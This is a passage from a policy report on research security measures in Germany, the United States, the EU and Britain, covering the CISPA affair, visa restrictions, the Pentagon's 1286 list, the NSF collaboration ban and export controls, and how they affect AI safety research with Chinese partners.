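The federal government intends to keep CISPA and is reorganising it together with Saarland. Bär announced that her ministry would itself again take its seat on the supervisory board. Markus Weißkopf of the newsletter Research.Table judged that power was moving from the centre's management to its shareholders, and so to politicians. He expected the case to have consequences for every research institution in Germany.

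One possible consequence is a "ten-point plan for strengthening research security", which was circulating unpublished in early October. Wiarda, who had seen it, wrote that carrying it out would be an attack on the institutional autonomy of research organisations and call into question the traditional relationship between the state and science. Henschel and colleagues report his criticism but not the ten points, so it is hard for anyone outside the ministries to judge whether it is too severe. His criticism also applies only to the draft as it stood then.

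Wiarda also objected that the plan contradicts advice the government already had. In May 2025 the German Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments on research policy, published a position paper called "Science and Security in Times of Global Political Upheaval". The Bundesregierung's *Maßnahmen zur Forschungssicherheit und zum Aufbau einer nationalen Plattform für Forschungssicherheit* (2025), which answers questions from the Left party, opens with the party's description of the position paper. The position paper deals with both research that is itself relevant to security and what the council calls knowledge security, which covers the unwanted outflow of knowledge.

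The government has meanwhile given the council (in German, the Wissenschaftsrat) a practical role. The council has agreed to run the service office of a new National Platform for Research Security, which is to support German institutions (Wissenschaftsrat, 2026). The platform's steering body has held its first meeting. Such an advisory service is based on the assumption that institutions will keep making their own decisions and need help to make them well, whereas the ten-point plan, if Wiarda has read it correctly, is based on the opposite assumption.

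CISPA's history gives some support to each. The centre did not secure its network or vet its partners properly when left to itself, and a ministry that provides most of its funding can reasonably insist on both. Bär has concluded that German science needs to become more professional about research security, especially with dual-use technology. But the ministry already had the power to insist, through the supervisory board and the budget, and was slow to use it, so more power would help only if the ministry used it sooner.

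A plan for all German institutions would also reach much further than one centre. DFG's *Freie Wissenschaft* (2026), a joint statement that appeared in the month of the audit, reports that about half of all German publications have co-authors abroad, around 400,000 international students and doctoral candidates study in the country, and some 70,000 university and research staff hold a foreign passport. The statement is a general defence of free science and does not concern CISPA. Anyone checking people or papers case by case would have to choose a small part of these totals, and would face the same difficulty in deciding which fields count as sensitive that defeated the Dutch bill.

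The EU already makes part of the decision. On 11 December 2025 the European Commission adopted rules that restrict or exclude institutions based in China from several parts of Horizon Europe's 2026–2027 work programme. In early 2026 Green members of parliament asked the German government how its own policy fitted with these rules. The Bundesregierung's *Forschungssicherheit und wissenschaftliche Kooperationen mit China* (2026) contains its reply of 30 March, less than three months before the CISPA affair began. The EU rules apply to applicants for EU money, so they would not have stopped a CISPA researcher from using the centre's ordinary budget to write a paper with a colleague in Beijing.

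Further cases have kept up the pressure. Handelsblatt reported on 16 July that other leading German researchers had sensitive contacts in China. On 4 December, *Professor der Bundeswehr-Uni forscht mit militärnahen Einrichtungen in China* (Eckert, 2026), an investigation for the newsroom Correctiv, described a professor at a university of the German armed forces with ties to military-linked Chinese institutions. Through his own company, the professor had enabled research on motors that could be used in drones. It is unclear in this case too whether sensitive knowledge reached China. The case did not involve visiting students, so neither a ban on CSC grants nor screening of foreign applicants would have caught it, but rules on professors' outside work might have.

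### The effect on AI security research

The clearest documented effect on AI safety research came on 22 June, when CISPA, a leading European centre for research on the security of AI systems, paused its cooperation with China. The pause depended on the partner's country, so it would have covered a joint project on protecting AI models as well as one on attacking them.

Nobody appears to have documented how many AI projects the pause stopped, or whether any have resumed. There is also no public count of how many of the centre's Chinese researchers have stayed, left or lost access to data. Bär's reported remarks on the audit covered the network, the supervisory board and the centre's partners, but not the future of the staff.

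Asar and colleagues asked whether CISPA had checked sensitive papers written with Chinese institutions, including papers on the manipulation of AI models, against German and European export control law before publication. If institutes begin to make such checks routinely, the burden will fall mainly on researchers who study attacks, and AI developers rely on these researchers to find weaknesses before criminals do. A group could avoid the checks by studying only harmless questions, but it would contribute less to safety.

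The affair could do the most damage to recruitment, although this is an inference. A German professor of AI security who has read about the 18 of 19 may hesitate to hire another Chinese applicant, however good. German equality law forbids employers to reject applicants because of their ethnic origin, but applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Chinese researchers already in Germany may decide to leave before they are asked to. Some would go to the United States or Britain, and others would return to China. Network security could not stop those who returned from taking with them what they had learned in Saarbrücken.

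## United States: visas, scholarship agreements and barred institutions

The national government is much more involved in the United States than in Germany, Sweden or the Netherlands. In Sweden and the Netherlands, universities decided which scholars to turn away. In the United States, consular officers can refuse visas to Chinese researchers, a congressional committee can press universities to drop scholarship schemes, and funding agencies can forbid work with particular Chinese institutions. Different parts of the government introduced these measures between 2020 and 2026, and passing one does not guarantee passing the others.

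### The visa proclamation of 2020

On 29 May 2020 President Donald Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States. It covers Chinese citizens who apply for an F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visa and have a tie to an organisation in China that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Current funding from such an organisation counts as a tie, as does working, studying or doing research there, now or in the past. A first degree from Beihang fifteen years ago therefore counts the same as a current job there.

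The proclamation exempts undergraduates, US permanent residents and spouses of American citizens. It also exempts people whose field would not help military-civil fusion, as judged by the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. AI researchers are unlikely to qualify for this last exemption, because the proclamation singles out critical and emerging technologies.

The proclamation's stated reason is that the Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdocs, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". The rule, however, applies to everyone with a barred institution on their CV. Graduates of the Seven Sons of National Defence can expect a refusal. The State Department has not published the list of organisations its officers use, so graduates of many other universities can only find out whether they are barred by applying.

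By early September 2020 the department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation. Its statistics for the 2021 fiscal year show just under 2,000 refusals. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) had estimated for CSET that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year, roughly a fifth of the Chinese students who start graduate science and engineering courses. The refusal count covers only people who applied, and a Beihang graduate who knows about earlier refusals may choose Singapore instead. The pandemic also reduced applications in 2021. Neither the refusal count nor the CSET estimate separates AI from other subjects.

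Under the proclamation, a consular officer would probably refuse the interpretability group's self-funded applicant, the engineer from Beihang, and could approve the linguist with the China Scholarship Council (CSC) grant. A ban on CSC money would have the opposite result. The proclamation's wording would also allow the State Department to decide that the council itself supports military-civil fusion, in which case CSC funding would count as a tie and every CSC graduate student would be ineligible. American universities were still enrolling CSC students in 2025, which suggests that the department doesn't read it that way.

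### A threat to revoke visas, then a welcome

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. He also promised closer scrutiny of future applicants from China and Hong Kong. He did not define "connections" or "critical fields". The Party has about 100 million members, so many students have a parent or teacher who belongs to it. CSC scholars would be especially at risk of losing their visas, because support for the Party's leadership is a condition of their grant.

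The announcement alarmed universities. *Trump's Student Visa Ban Risks Undermining U.S. Scientific Edge, Say Experts*, an Associated Press story carried by The Yeshiva World, quotes Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reif thought history would remember the administration for beginning the country's decline, because it did not understand the importance of gathering talented people from around the world. Erica Zhang, a recent George Washington University graduate waiting for a green card, called the policy racist and expected it to extend to Chinese people who were not students.

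Trump took a friendlier tone within two weeks. In June, when he announced a trade arrangement with China, he wrote that Chinese students at American universities had "always been good with me". In August he said the United States would admit 600,000 of them, more than twice the number then enrolled. The White House said the figure covered two years of visas and did not reflect a change in policy.

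The explanation was accurate in at least one respect, because none of Trump's remarks amended the proclamation. It lasts until a president ends it, and Joe Biden kept it throughout his term. A Chinese graduate applying for an American doctorate is therefore subject to the 2020 text, whatever Trump has said about students in general. Since June 2025 consular officers have also told student visa applicants of all nationalities to make their social media profiles public so that officers can examine them.

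Uncertainty about visas can matter as much to a research group as the rules themselves. A supervisor who offers a student a place in February doesn't know whether the student will arrive in September, or be able to return after a family visit home. This uncertainty gives a supervisor with two equally good applicants a reason to choose the one who is not Chinese. Nobody publishes data on such choices, so their effect on AI safety groups is unknown.

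### The congressional letters about the CSC

The visa rules did not end American universities' partnerships with the CSC. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to seven universities that had them: Dartmouth College, the University of Notre Dame, Temple University, the University of Tennessee, and the University of California campuses at Davis, Irvine and Riverside. Campus Reform's *UT Knoxville ends deal after Congress flags China-linked scholarship program* describes the letter to Tennessee, in which the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, accused the CSC of exploiting American universities and helping China advance in science and military technology. He asked for information by 22 July about the participating students, their research funding and the university's oversight of the agreement.

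Tennessee ended the agreement on 10 July, two days after receiving the letter and twelve days before its answers were due. The provost, John Zomchick, told the CSC that their memorandum of understanding was "not an enforceable legal document". The agreement was therefore easy to leave and had given the CSC no legal hold over the university.

Tennessee had signed the agreement only in 2024. It allowed up to ten doctoral and ten master's students a year, but just three had enrolled through it. The CSC was to pay for travel and in-state tuition, and the university would pay the rest of the tuition, a stipend and health insurance. The Dutch concern about unpaid labour hardly applies here, since Tennessee was paying a large part of the cost itself. It presumably wanted the students and the "long-term research collaboration" named in the agreement.

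The committee bases its case mainly on the scheme's design, especially its priority fields and the duty to return. These features show that China expects to gain knowledge, but not that the knowledge is military. Campus Reform reports no evidence about what the three students at Tennessee worked on. They had presumably passed the visa check, which already excludes graduate students with known ties to military-civil fusion. Ending the agreement therefore mainly affected students whom the State Department had judged acceptable.

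The committee could reply that visa officers check a student's past, but the return clause covers what the student does after studying in the United States. A graduate of a civilian university can study in Tennessee and then take a job at a defence institute in China. This is a better argument than any based on the students' backgrounds, but it applies equally to Chinese students who pay for their own studies and decide to go home.

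The publicity overstated how much the other universities had to give up. Notre Dame said it had already moved to end its agreement. Dartmouth said it had also decided to stop and had taken fewer than ten participants in a decade. The University of North Texas had ended its CSC partnership in 2020. As at Gothenburg, CSC scholars could still apply individually, but fewer of them could afford to come without the shared tuition.

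After Tennessee left, its spokesperson said it was still "assessing the potential impact" on the three students. The university has not explained its reasons, so it is hard to tell whether it agreed with the committee or wanted to avoid a fight with Congress over three places.

### How an institution gets on the 1286 list

Federal agencies fund much joint research, so they have more power over it than letters from Congress do. The most important list for universities is the Pentagon's 1286 list, which names foreign research institutions that the Pentagon considers a risk to the work it funds. Congress ordered the list in section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for 2019.

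The law gives several grounds for listing an institution, and one is enough:

- a history of improper technology transfer, theft of intellectual property or espionage;
- operating under the direction of a foreign military or intelligence agency;
- recruiting foreigners in order to pass knowledge to military or intelligence projects, or hiding a person's or institution's ties to such agencies;
- posing a serious risk of improper transfer of research that is not public.

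The Pentagon summarises this as "problematic activity". An earlier announcement, reproduced in HSToday's *Strengthening Efforts to Counter Unwanted Foreign Influence at Institutions of Higher Education*, defines the term as conduct that increases the risk of misappropriation of Pentagon-funded research, breaches of research integrity or foreign government interference. The last ground in the law is so broad that officials could apply it to almost any strong technical university that also does defence work. If China kept such a list, the same ground could cover many American universities.

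The list mostly served as a warning until October 2025, the start of the 2026 fiscal year, when it became a funding ban. According to *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name), the department cannot fund fundamental research (research intended for open publication) that involves collaboration with a listed institution or its employees, or use of its equipment. Researchers must disclose any affiliation with a listed institution, and the department warns that working with an affiliated individual may count against them when they apply for federal funding.

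The 1286 rule applies to fundamental research intended for open publication, even though American export control law exempts such research on the theory that nothing in it needs protecting. The two policies can be reconciled if the concern is what collaborators learn before publication, as the Dutch government argued for its own bill, or the money and prestige flowing to institutions that also serve the military. But a paper on a published method, using public data and an open-weight model, gives a collaborator very little that they could not download.

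### Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong

On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon published a new edition of its blacklist, which names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Frontado (2026), in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities*, counted 88 in mainland China. All of the Seven Sons are on the list. The University of Illinois told its staff that the new edition had more than 25 additions. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, named Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University as the most prominent civilian additions.

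The Department of War announced that all 130 institutions had been "confirmed to engage in activities" that make the misappropriation of American research more likely. As Frontado notes, the department gave no evidence about individual institutions. There may be good reasons to keep some of that evidence secret, but without it outsiders can't distinguish a university that stole research from one that only seemed likely to.

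Calling Shanghai Jiao Tong "civilian" is not a complete defence either, because the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's database records defence laboratories there working on ships and materials. The Pentagon could have listed only those laboratories, as it did at several other universities. At Huazhong University of Science and Technology, for example, it listed only a defence laboratory for image processing. But it listed the whole of Shanghai Jiao Tong, so the ban covers the university's philosophers and machine learning researchers as well as its naval engineers.

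Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, called the additions "a watershed moment in US science policy" in China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). He thought Washington was becoming less willing to distinguish elite civilian universities from defence institutions. Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, asked whether the aim was to prevent identifiable military uses, slow Chinese science or simply reduce contact. China Daily is a state newspaper and presumably chose critics who shared its view, but Teng's question is still worth answering, because a list meant to prevent identifiable military uses would probably name laboratories and projects more often than whole universities.

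In *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar Quoted by Kharon Regarding Updates to Pentagon's Section 1286* (2026), Nazak Nikakhtar, who chairs the national security practice at the law firm Wiley, describes the additions to the list as typical of how the government regulates. Nikakhtar says the government first uses a new power "narrowly with easily defensible targets" to see what the legal risks are. If that is right, universities not yet on the list may be added in the next edition.

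The Jerusalem Post reported in August that the Pentagon had followed the list by ordering 30 American universities to audit their foreign collaborations and send in the results by the end of the month. The universities had to check whether sensitive research was exposed and end "problematic partnerships". The order covered collaborations with listed institutions and with organisations connected to renamed Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres.

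### The National Science Foundation's ban

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the basic computer science research at American universities, so its rules matter more to academic AI research than the Pentagon's. Until 2026 it relied mostly on disclosure and individual review. Universities had to report larger sums from countries of concern, such as China. In 2024 the NSF introduced a procedure called TRUST, starting with quantum research, to check applicants' foreign posts and funding and any foreseeable military use of the work. If the NSF found a risk, it could ask for safeguards and still fund the project.

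On 8 July 2026 the agency announced that it would give up this approach for listed institutions. In NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a letter to the research community, it reasons that the government has already found these institutions' behaviour serious enough to restrict, so safeguards are "not sufficient". The planned rule has two parts:

- Projects: NSF money may not pay for research in collaboration with a listed organisation or its employees.
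- People: senior and key personnel on an NSF award may not hold a post at a listed organisation or receive research support from one while the award lasts, even for unrelated work.

When they submit a proposal, the university and the senior researchers must certify that they comply. The university must also find and stop any prohibited activity before it spends the money.

Ohio State University counted 12 lists in the letter's appendix. According to UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, they include the 1286 list and the Commerce Department's Entity List, and come from agencies such as the Pentagon, Commerce, the Treasury, the State Department and the Federal Communications Commission. UCSF notes that Congress and the agencies created the lists under different laws and for different purposes.

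Hu (2026), in *NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, objects mainly that the lists were created for other purposes. The Pentagon's separate 1260H list of Chinese military companies was meant to keep them out of its supply chain, the communications list restricts equipment, and the Entity List leaves published basic research alone. Hu argues that none of them prohibits joint papers. He is largely right about their original purposes, but a funder can stop funding a collaboration that is legal. A stronger objection would be that a company was listed because of its telephone equipment, and nobody then assessed whether a joint paper with its researchers carried any risk.

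Moolenaar welcomed the policy in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar NSF's Commonsense Reforms Protect Taxpayer-Funded Research*, calling it straightforward to keep federal money away from collaborations with Chinese organisations that threaten national security or abuse human rights. The NSF said that matching the Pentagon's approach would make the rules more consistent and reduce paperwork. This argument has some merit, since looking up a name is quicker than assessing a project. In exchange, the agency gave up trying to weigh the security risk against the benefit of working together, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*.

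### How much of Chinese research the ban covers

Early reports differed over the ban's reach. *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes the magazine Science as saying that it covered "nearly all Chinese research institutions". A few days later the Chinese medical news site DXY (2026), in *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规*, searched the lists as they stood on 14 July and did not find Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang University named as whole institutions. On 23 July the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to a list that the NSF had already adopted, which also widened the planned NSF ban.

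The new 1286 list still does not include Tsinghua, Peking University or Zhejiang University as whole universities, nor does it include the Shanghai AI Lab or the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Tsinghua's absence matters for AI safety because it produces more safety papers than any other institution in China.

Other important partners are on US lists of restricted institutions. The 1286 list includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences "and select affiliates". It names ten of the academy's institutes and centres, including the Institute of Computing Technology but not the Institute of Automation, a founder of China's AI safety association. It is unclear whether the NSF ban applies only to those ten. A cautious university lawyer would assume that it covers the whole academy, because the academy itself is listed. The Beijing Academy of AI, another founder of the association,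 has been on the Entity List since March 2025, which would bring it under the ban too.

The list also names one part of Tsinghua, its Center for International Security and Strategy. For years the center has held unofficial talks with American experts on AI and national security, including a series with the Brookings Institution. The Pentagon's funding ban applies to research, so a privately funded dialogue could continue. But an American professor with a Pentagon grant might reasonably hesitate to write a report on AI risks with the center's staff.

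### A joint safety project under the new rules

Both newly listed Shanghai universities do AI safety research. Ma and colleagues (2025) at Fudan led *Safety at Scale*, a survey of attacks on large AI models and defences against them, with co-authors at American universities including Duke and Purdue. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong have built tests of whether AI agents recognise dangerous situations.

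*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) came from the kind of joint project that the rules would change. The team included researchers at Yale, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), as well as in Canada and Switzerland. The paper examines what could go wrong when AI agents plan and carry out scientific experiments, for instance if a user asks one to make a dangerous chemical or an agent fails to notice a hazard. It recommends controls on users, safety training for agents, and more attention to how the laboratory or other environment responds to an agent's actions.

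Once the NSF ban is in force, whether the Yale and Shanghai researchers could test these recommendations in a new project would depend on who pays for the Yale side.

| Funder of the Yale side | Can Yale work with Shanghai Jiao Tong? |
|---|---|
| Pentagon | No, and this has applied since the July 2026 listing |
| NSF | No, once the planned ban takes effect |
| Private foundation | Yes, but a senior researcher who also has an NSF award could not take a post or research money from Shanghai |

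Both agencies' bans apply whatever the subject of the research, with no exception for work that would make AI safer. They also apply whether or not the project would use unpublished American technology. Neither ban would block a study of missile guidance with an unlisted university, though export controls might.

The NSF has not defined "collaboration". The University of Kentucky told its researchers that the agency seemed to be reading the term broadly and might include co-authorship. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), a law firm's advice to universities, adds data sharing and visiting scholars to the activities that might count. If the Yale group published its test software and the Shanghai group used it for a separate paper, that would probably be safe. It is not yet clear whether the two groups could discuss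 the results every week and then publish separately. A doctoral student in Shanghai may not be an "employee" of the university, but Yale would be unwise to rely on that, since the ban also covers collaboration with the institution itself.

Steptoe warns that a wrong certification could lead to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover damages from anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim for federal money. Whistleblowers can also start such cases. The firm therefore advises universities to have a central office, rather than individual professors, handle grant applications and check every partner. An office with hundreds of applications to check and a large penalty for mistakes will tend to refuse doubtful cases, whatever their scientific value.

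A university can also be added to the 1286 list after researchers have planned a project with it. A Yale researcher planning a project with Shanghai Jiao Tong in June 2026 would not have found the university on the list, but by August the project would have been ineligible for Pentagon funding. Simon fears that future additions could affect existing relationships in the same way. A three-year safety project with an unlisted partner such as Tsinghua now carries that risk.

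The Shanghai student could instead apply for a doctorate at Yale. The NSF rule would not prevent them from working on the project, because they would no longer be employed by Shanghai Jiao Tong. The visa proclamation might still prevent it, because it takes past study into account. The State Department decides separately from the Pentagon which universities support military-civil fusion, but a consular officer who saw Shanghai Jiao Tong on the Pentagon's list would have an obvious reason to ask questions.

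Private money is the most realistic way to keep the project going. Foundations already pay for much AI safety research, so the field may be less exposed than materials science, for example. But American universities often fund students and computers from several grants at once, and a group would have to show that no federal money had gone into the joint work. Working with NIH-funded colleagues might also be complicated. SEJ's *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators* reports that officials have asked some NIH grantees to remove papers with foreign co-authors from their progress reports, without publishing any formal rule.

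There is no public count of AI safety projects that the listings have ended, so the effect can only be inferred from the wording of the rules and from universities' warnings to staff.

### What researchers won and what they still oppose

The NSF had planned to introduce the ban on 1 October 2026, the start of the 2027 fiscal year. It tied that date to a new version of its general grant rules, which attracted more than 3,000 comments. A second draft appeared on 28 October, with comments due by 27 November, so the ban was still a proposal in early December. However, according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page, the NSF has begun to incorporate the restrictions before they formally apply.

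The revision gave researchers part of what they wanted. In *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB thanks the agency for tying the ban to named government lists and for continuing to protect international conferences and other open, reciprocal exchanges of scientific information. A biologist or AI researcher can therefore still attend a conference where people from Fudan speak. FASEB's approval of the lists shows that some scientific societies object less to a ban with clear limits than to an open-ended power to judge foreign ties.

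The first draft had contained such a power. In August the American Council on Education (2026), which represents colleges and universities, objected that the NSF was widening the definition of a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" to include programmes sponsored by countries of concern. Congress had meant the term for schemes that pay scientists to move knowledge abroad. The wider wording might have covered an ordinary CSC scholarship. The second draft returned to the definition in the law.

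McKenzie (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, that research organisations still expected the restrictions to complicate universities' compliance work and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

Two wider proposals could make the details of the NSF's rule less important. Moolenaar's House bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), would extend the ban on working with listed institutions to research funded by any federal agency. Senator Jim Banks introduced the same bill, and both versions went to committees in May.

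On 29 May, the White House budget office proposed a still broader rule. According to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, the rule would in effect extend to every agency a restriction that has applied to NASA since 2011. That restriction bars NASA from funding any bilateral work with China, whether or not the Chinese partner is on a list. The proposed rule would also give political appointees more control over grants in general.

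Nearly 500,000 people and organisations commented on the grant rule. China Daily reports that the Washington Post examined 50,000 of the comments and found at least 88 per cent opposed. About 6 per cent were in favour, and most of those were copies of one form letter. Commenters are not a random sample of scientists or the public, and many objected to parts of the rule unrelated to China. The Quincy Institute did address China directly, warning of "a near-complete decoupling" of the two scientific communities and complaining that the government had offered only a general security concern as justification. *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports physicists' warnings that limits on international work could keep Americans out of discoveries like that of the Higgs boson, which depended on very large international teams.

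In September Congress barred the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) from completing its proposed grants rule before 11 December 2026. The American Institute of Biological Sciences' appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* asks scientists to press for an extension. Without one, OMB could issue the rule as soon as the block expires, and an American group with federal funding could then lose the option of a joint safety project with Tsinghua as well.

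## Export controls on what researchers tell each other

A private grant would free the Yale and Shanghai researchers from the bans on federal money, but not from export control law, which applies no matter who pays for the research. Governments wrote that law for goods such as machine tools, missile parts and fast computers, then extended it to knowledge because a country with the drawings and know-how can build them itself. The law now covers emails, video calls and, in the United States, conversations in an office. It exempts most open academic work, so most AI safety research needs no licence. The difficult cases involve companies' unpublished material, partners on a government list, and anything close to chip design.

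### When a conversation counts as an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. (The State Department has separate, stricter rules for weapons.) "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending technology abroad is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. A professor can make a deemed export by explaining a manufacturing process to a foreign visitor at a whiteboard, or by letting the visitor inspect equipment closely enough to learn how it works.

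Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of Canada therefore counts as Canadian. Under an older American notice, reproduced on the legal site vLex, citizenship determined the country in such cases. According to the same notice, the United States was one of the few members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, to control these releases, known as deemed exports.

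The rule does not apply to green card holders, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. Most Chinese doctoral students are on temporary visas, so the rule applies to them whether the China Scholarship Council (CSC), their parents or the university pays for their stay.

### From the control list to the licence

A university's export control office has to check whether the technology is on the control list, whether anyone will release it to a foreign national, whether an exclusion applies, and whether the release needs a licence.

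The Commerce Control List describes items by their technical properties, and each entry shows which destinations require a licence. Anything subject to the regulations but not on the list is classed as EAR99. These items rarely need a licence unless they are going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted organisation or a weapons programme. Most of the code that a doctoral student in AI writes would be EAR99 if the regulations applied to it at all.

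If the technology is on the list, the office has to work out what the student will learn. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, because running a program doesn't show how someone wrote it. The same reasoning applies to machines, since a student who logs in to a computing cluster learns nothing about how to manufacture its chips.

The regulations exclude most university work because they don't cover published information, teaching in regular courses, or the results of fundamental research. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share such results, and if the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

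"Published" also has a broader meaning than in ordinary speech. It includes a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that someone sends to a foreign co-author, provided they intend to make it public if a journal or conference accepts it. An American can therefore email a draft on interpretability to a co-author at Tsinghua without a licence.

When no exclusion applies, the university needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the student's home country. The bureau reviews the application as though the university were sending the technology there. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its staff, advises that most university research does not involve deemed exports.

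A university that sponsors a postdoc for an H-1B work visa has to classify the postdoc's project before the postdoc arrives. Buchalter's *Borderline* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the employer must certify in the visa petition either that the worker needs no export licence or that the employer will get one before giving the worker access to controlled technology. Doctoral students usually come on student visas, which don't involve this petition.

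### How a project loses the exclusion

A contract can take a project out of the exclusion without anyone in the laboratory noticing. Suppose a company funds a study of its own model and asks to review the paper before publication. The company may check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information it gave the researchers, and may ask for a short delay to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. If the contract lets the company stop publication for any other reason, the results become subject to the regulations because the researchers are no longer free to publish them.

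Limits on who may take part can also put the exclusion at risk. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, tells its staff that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no citizenship-based restrictions on the research team.

Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* is stricter still, and rules out publication or citizenship limits that a researcher accepts "explicitly or unofficially". A professor who informally agrees to keep Chinese students off a project to reassure a sponsor could therefore bring the project's results under export controls for every other foreign student in the group.

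The exclusion also covers only the results of the research. If a company lends a research group controlled technology, that technology stays controlled even if the group publishes everything it discovers.

Results that lose the exclusion don't necessarily need a licence. The office has to go back to the control list, and results that aren't on it will usually be EAR99. Results can also become subject to the regulations during a project, when someone decides to keep them secret, and they qualify for the exclusion again once all restrictions have ended.

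The regulations don't clearly address AI security researchers who hold back a finding for a few weeks while the developer fixes the weakness. The exclusion probably still applies because they intend to publish, but it probably doesn't if the developer can extend the delay indefinitely.

### What the Entity List forbids

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. For the Seven Sons of National Defence and the Beijing Academy of AI, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including EAR99 items. An American group therefore needs a licence to send them a laboratory computer or a company's unpublished code. It can write a paper with them without one, because the regulations don't apply to published information or fundamental research, although the funding rules may forbid using federal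 money for the work.

Organisations have misread this distinction. In May 2019, after the Commerce Department listed the Chinese company Huawei, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large publisher of engineering journals, told its editors to stop using Huawei employees as peer reviewers. Chinese scientists protested, and IEEE lifted the restriction within days of it becoming public, after the department clarified the rules.

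Visiting students are a harder case because a student enrolled at Beihang, a listed university, may take back what they learn during a year in California. This makes no difference if the project is open, but if it uses a company's confidential material, a cautious office has reason to treat telling the student as telling Beihang.

The list may soon cover more organisations. A 2025 rule extended it to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, which could include university spin-offs. The department suspended the rule in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

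### The European Union and Norway

The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation mainly controls what leaves the EU. Emailing listed technology to Shanghai, describing it over the phone to someone there, or putting it on a server that people outside the EU can open all count as exports, but explaining it to a Chinese student in Delft does not.

The regulation also covers technical assistance, including training, for residents of other countries who are temporarily in the EU, which is the one partial equivalent of the deemed export. This applies only if the assistance is linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and the provider knows of the link or the authorities have given notice of it.

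The EU exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which it defines as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. The American exclusion depends instead on whether researchers are free to publish the work. A group that builds a monitor for AI agents and publishes everything would qualify in the United States, but might not qualify in Europe until the results were public. A study of how models store facts, done under a secrecy agreement, could qualify in Europe but not in the United States. The difference matters only for listed technology, and the EU's control list has no entry for interpretability methods.

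American export controls also apply to American technology in Europe. If a Dutch university shows controlled American technology to a Chinese researcher, this is a deemed re-export and may need permission from the US government. One exemption covers regular employees whom the university has screened for ties to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Continuing payments from such a country count as a tie and create a presumption of risk. The source of a scholar's income can therefore decide the outcome, unlike under the American deemed export rule. CSC doctoral students in the Netherlands would generally not qualify for the exemption anyway, because they are not employees.

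Norway, which is outside the EU, has considered broader controls. In 2022 its foreign ministry proposed requiring a licence to share knowledge in certain sensitive fields with foreign nationals, including people already in Norway.

### Britain checks the person before the visa

Britain vets many foreign researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which requires them to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before applying for a visa to study or do research in certain fields. For doctorates, these fields cover much of engineering, physics, chemistry, materials science, mathematics and computer science, including AI. A Chinese applicant in interpretability would normally need a certificate even if the project used only public models.

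Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 951 in 2021, according to Technology Times' *Scientists students entry to UK refused amid China crackdown* (2023). Part of the last increase must come from changes in the scheme, because the government added advanced conventional military technology to it in late 2020 and extended the checks from students to employed researchers in 2021. Without the number of applications each year, the refusals don't show how much stricter officials became.

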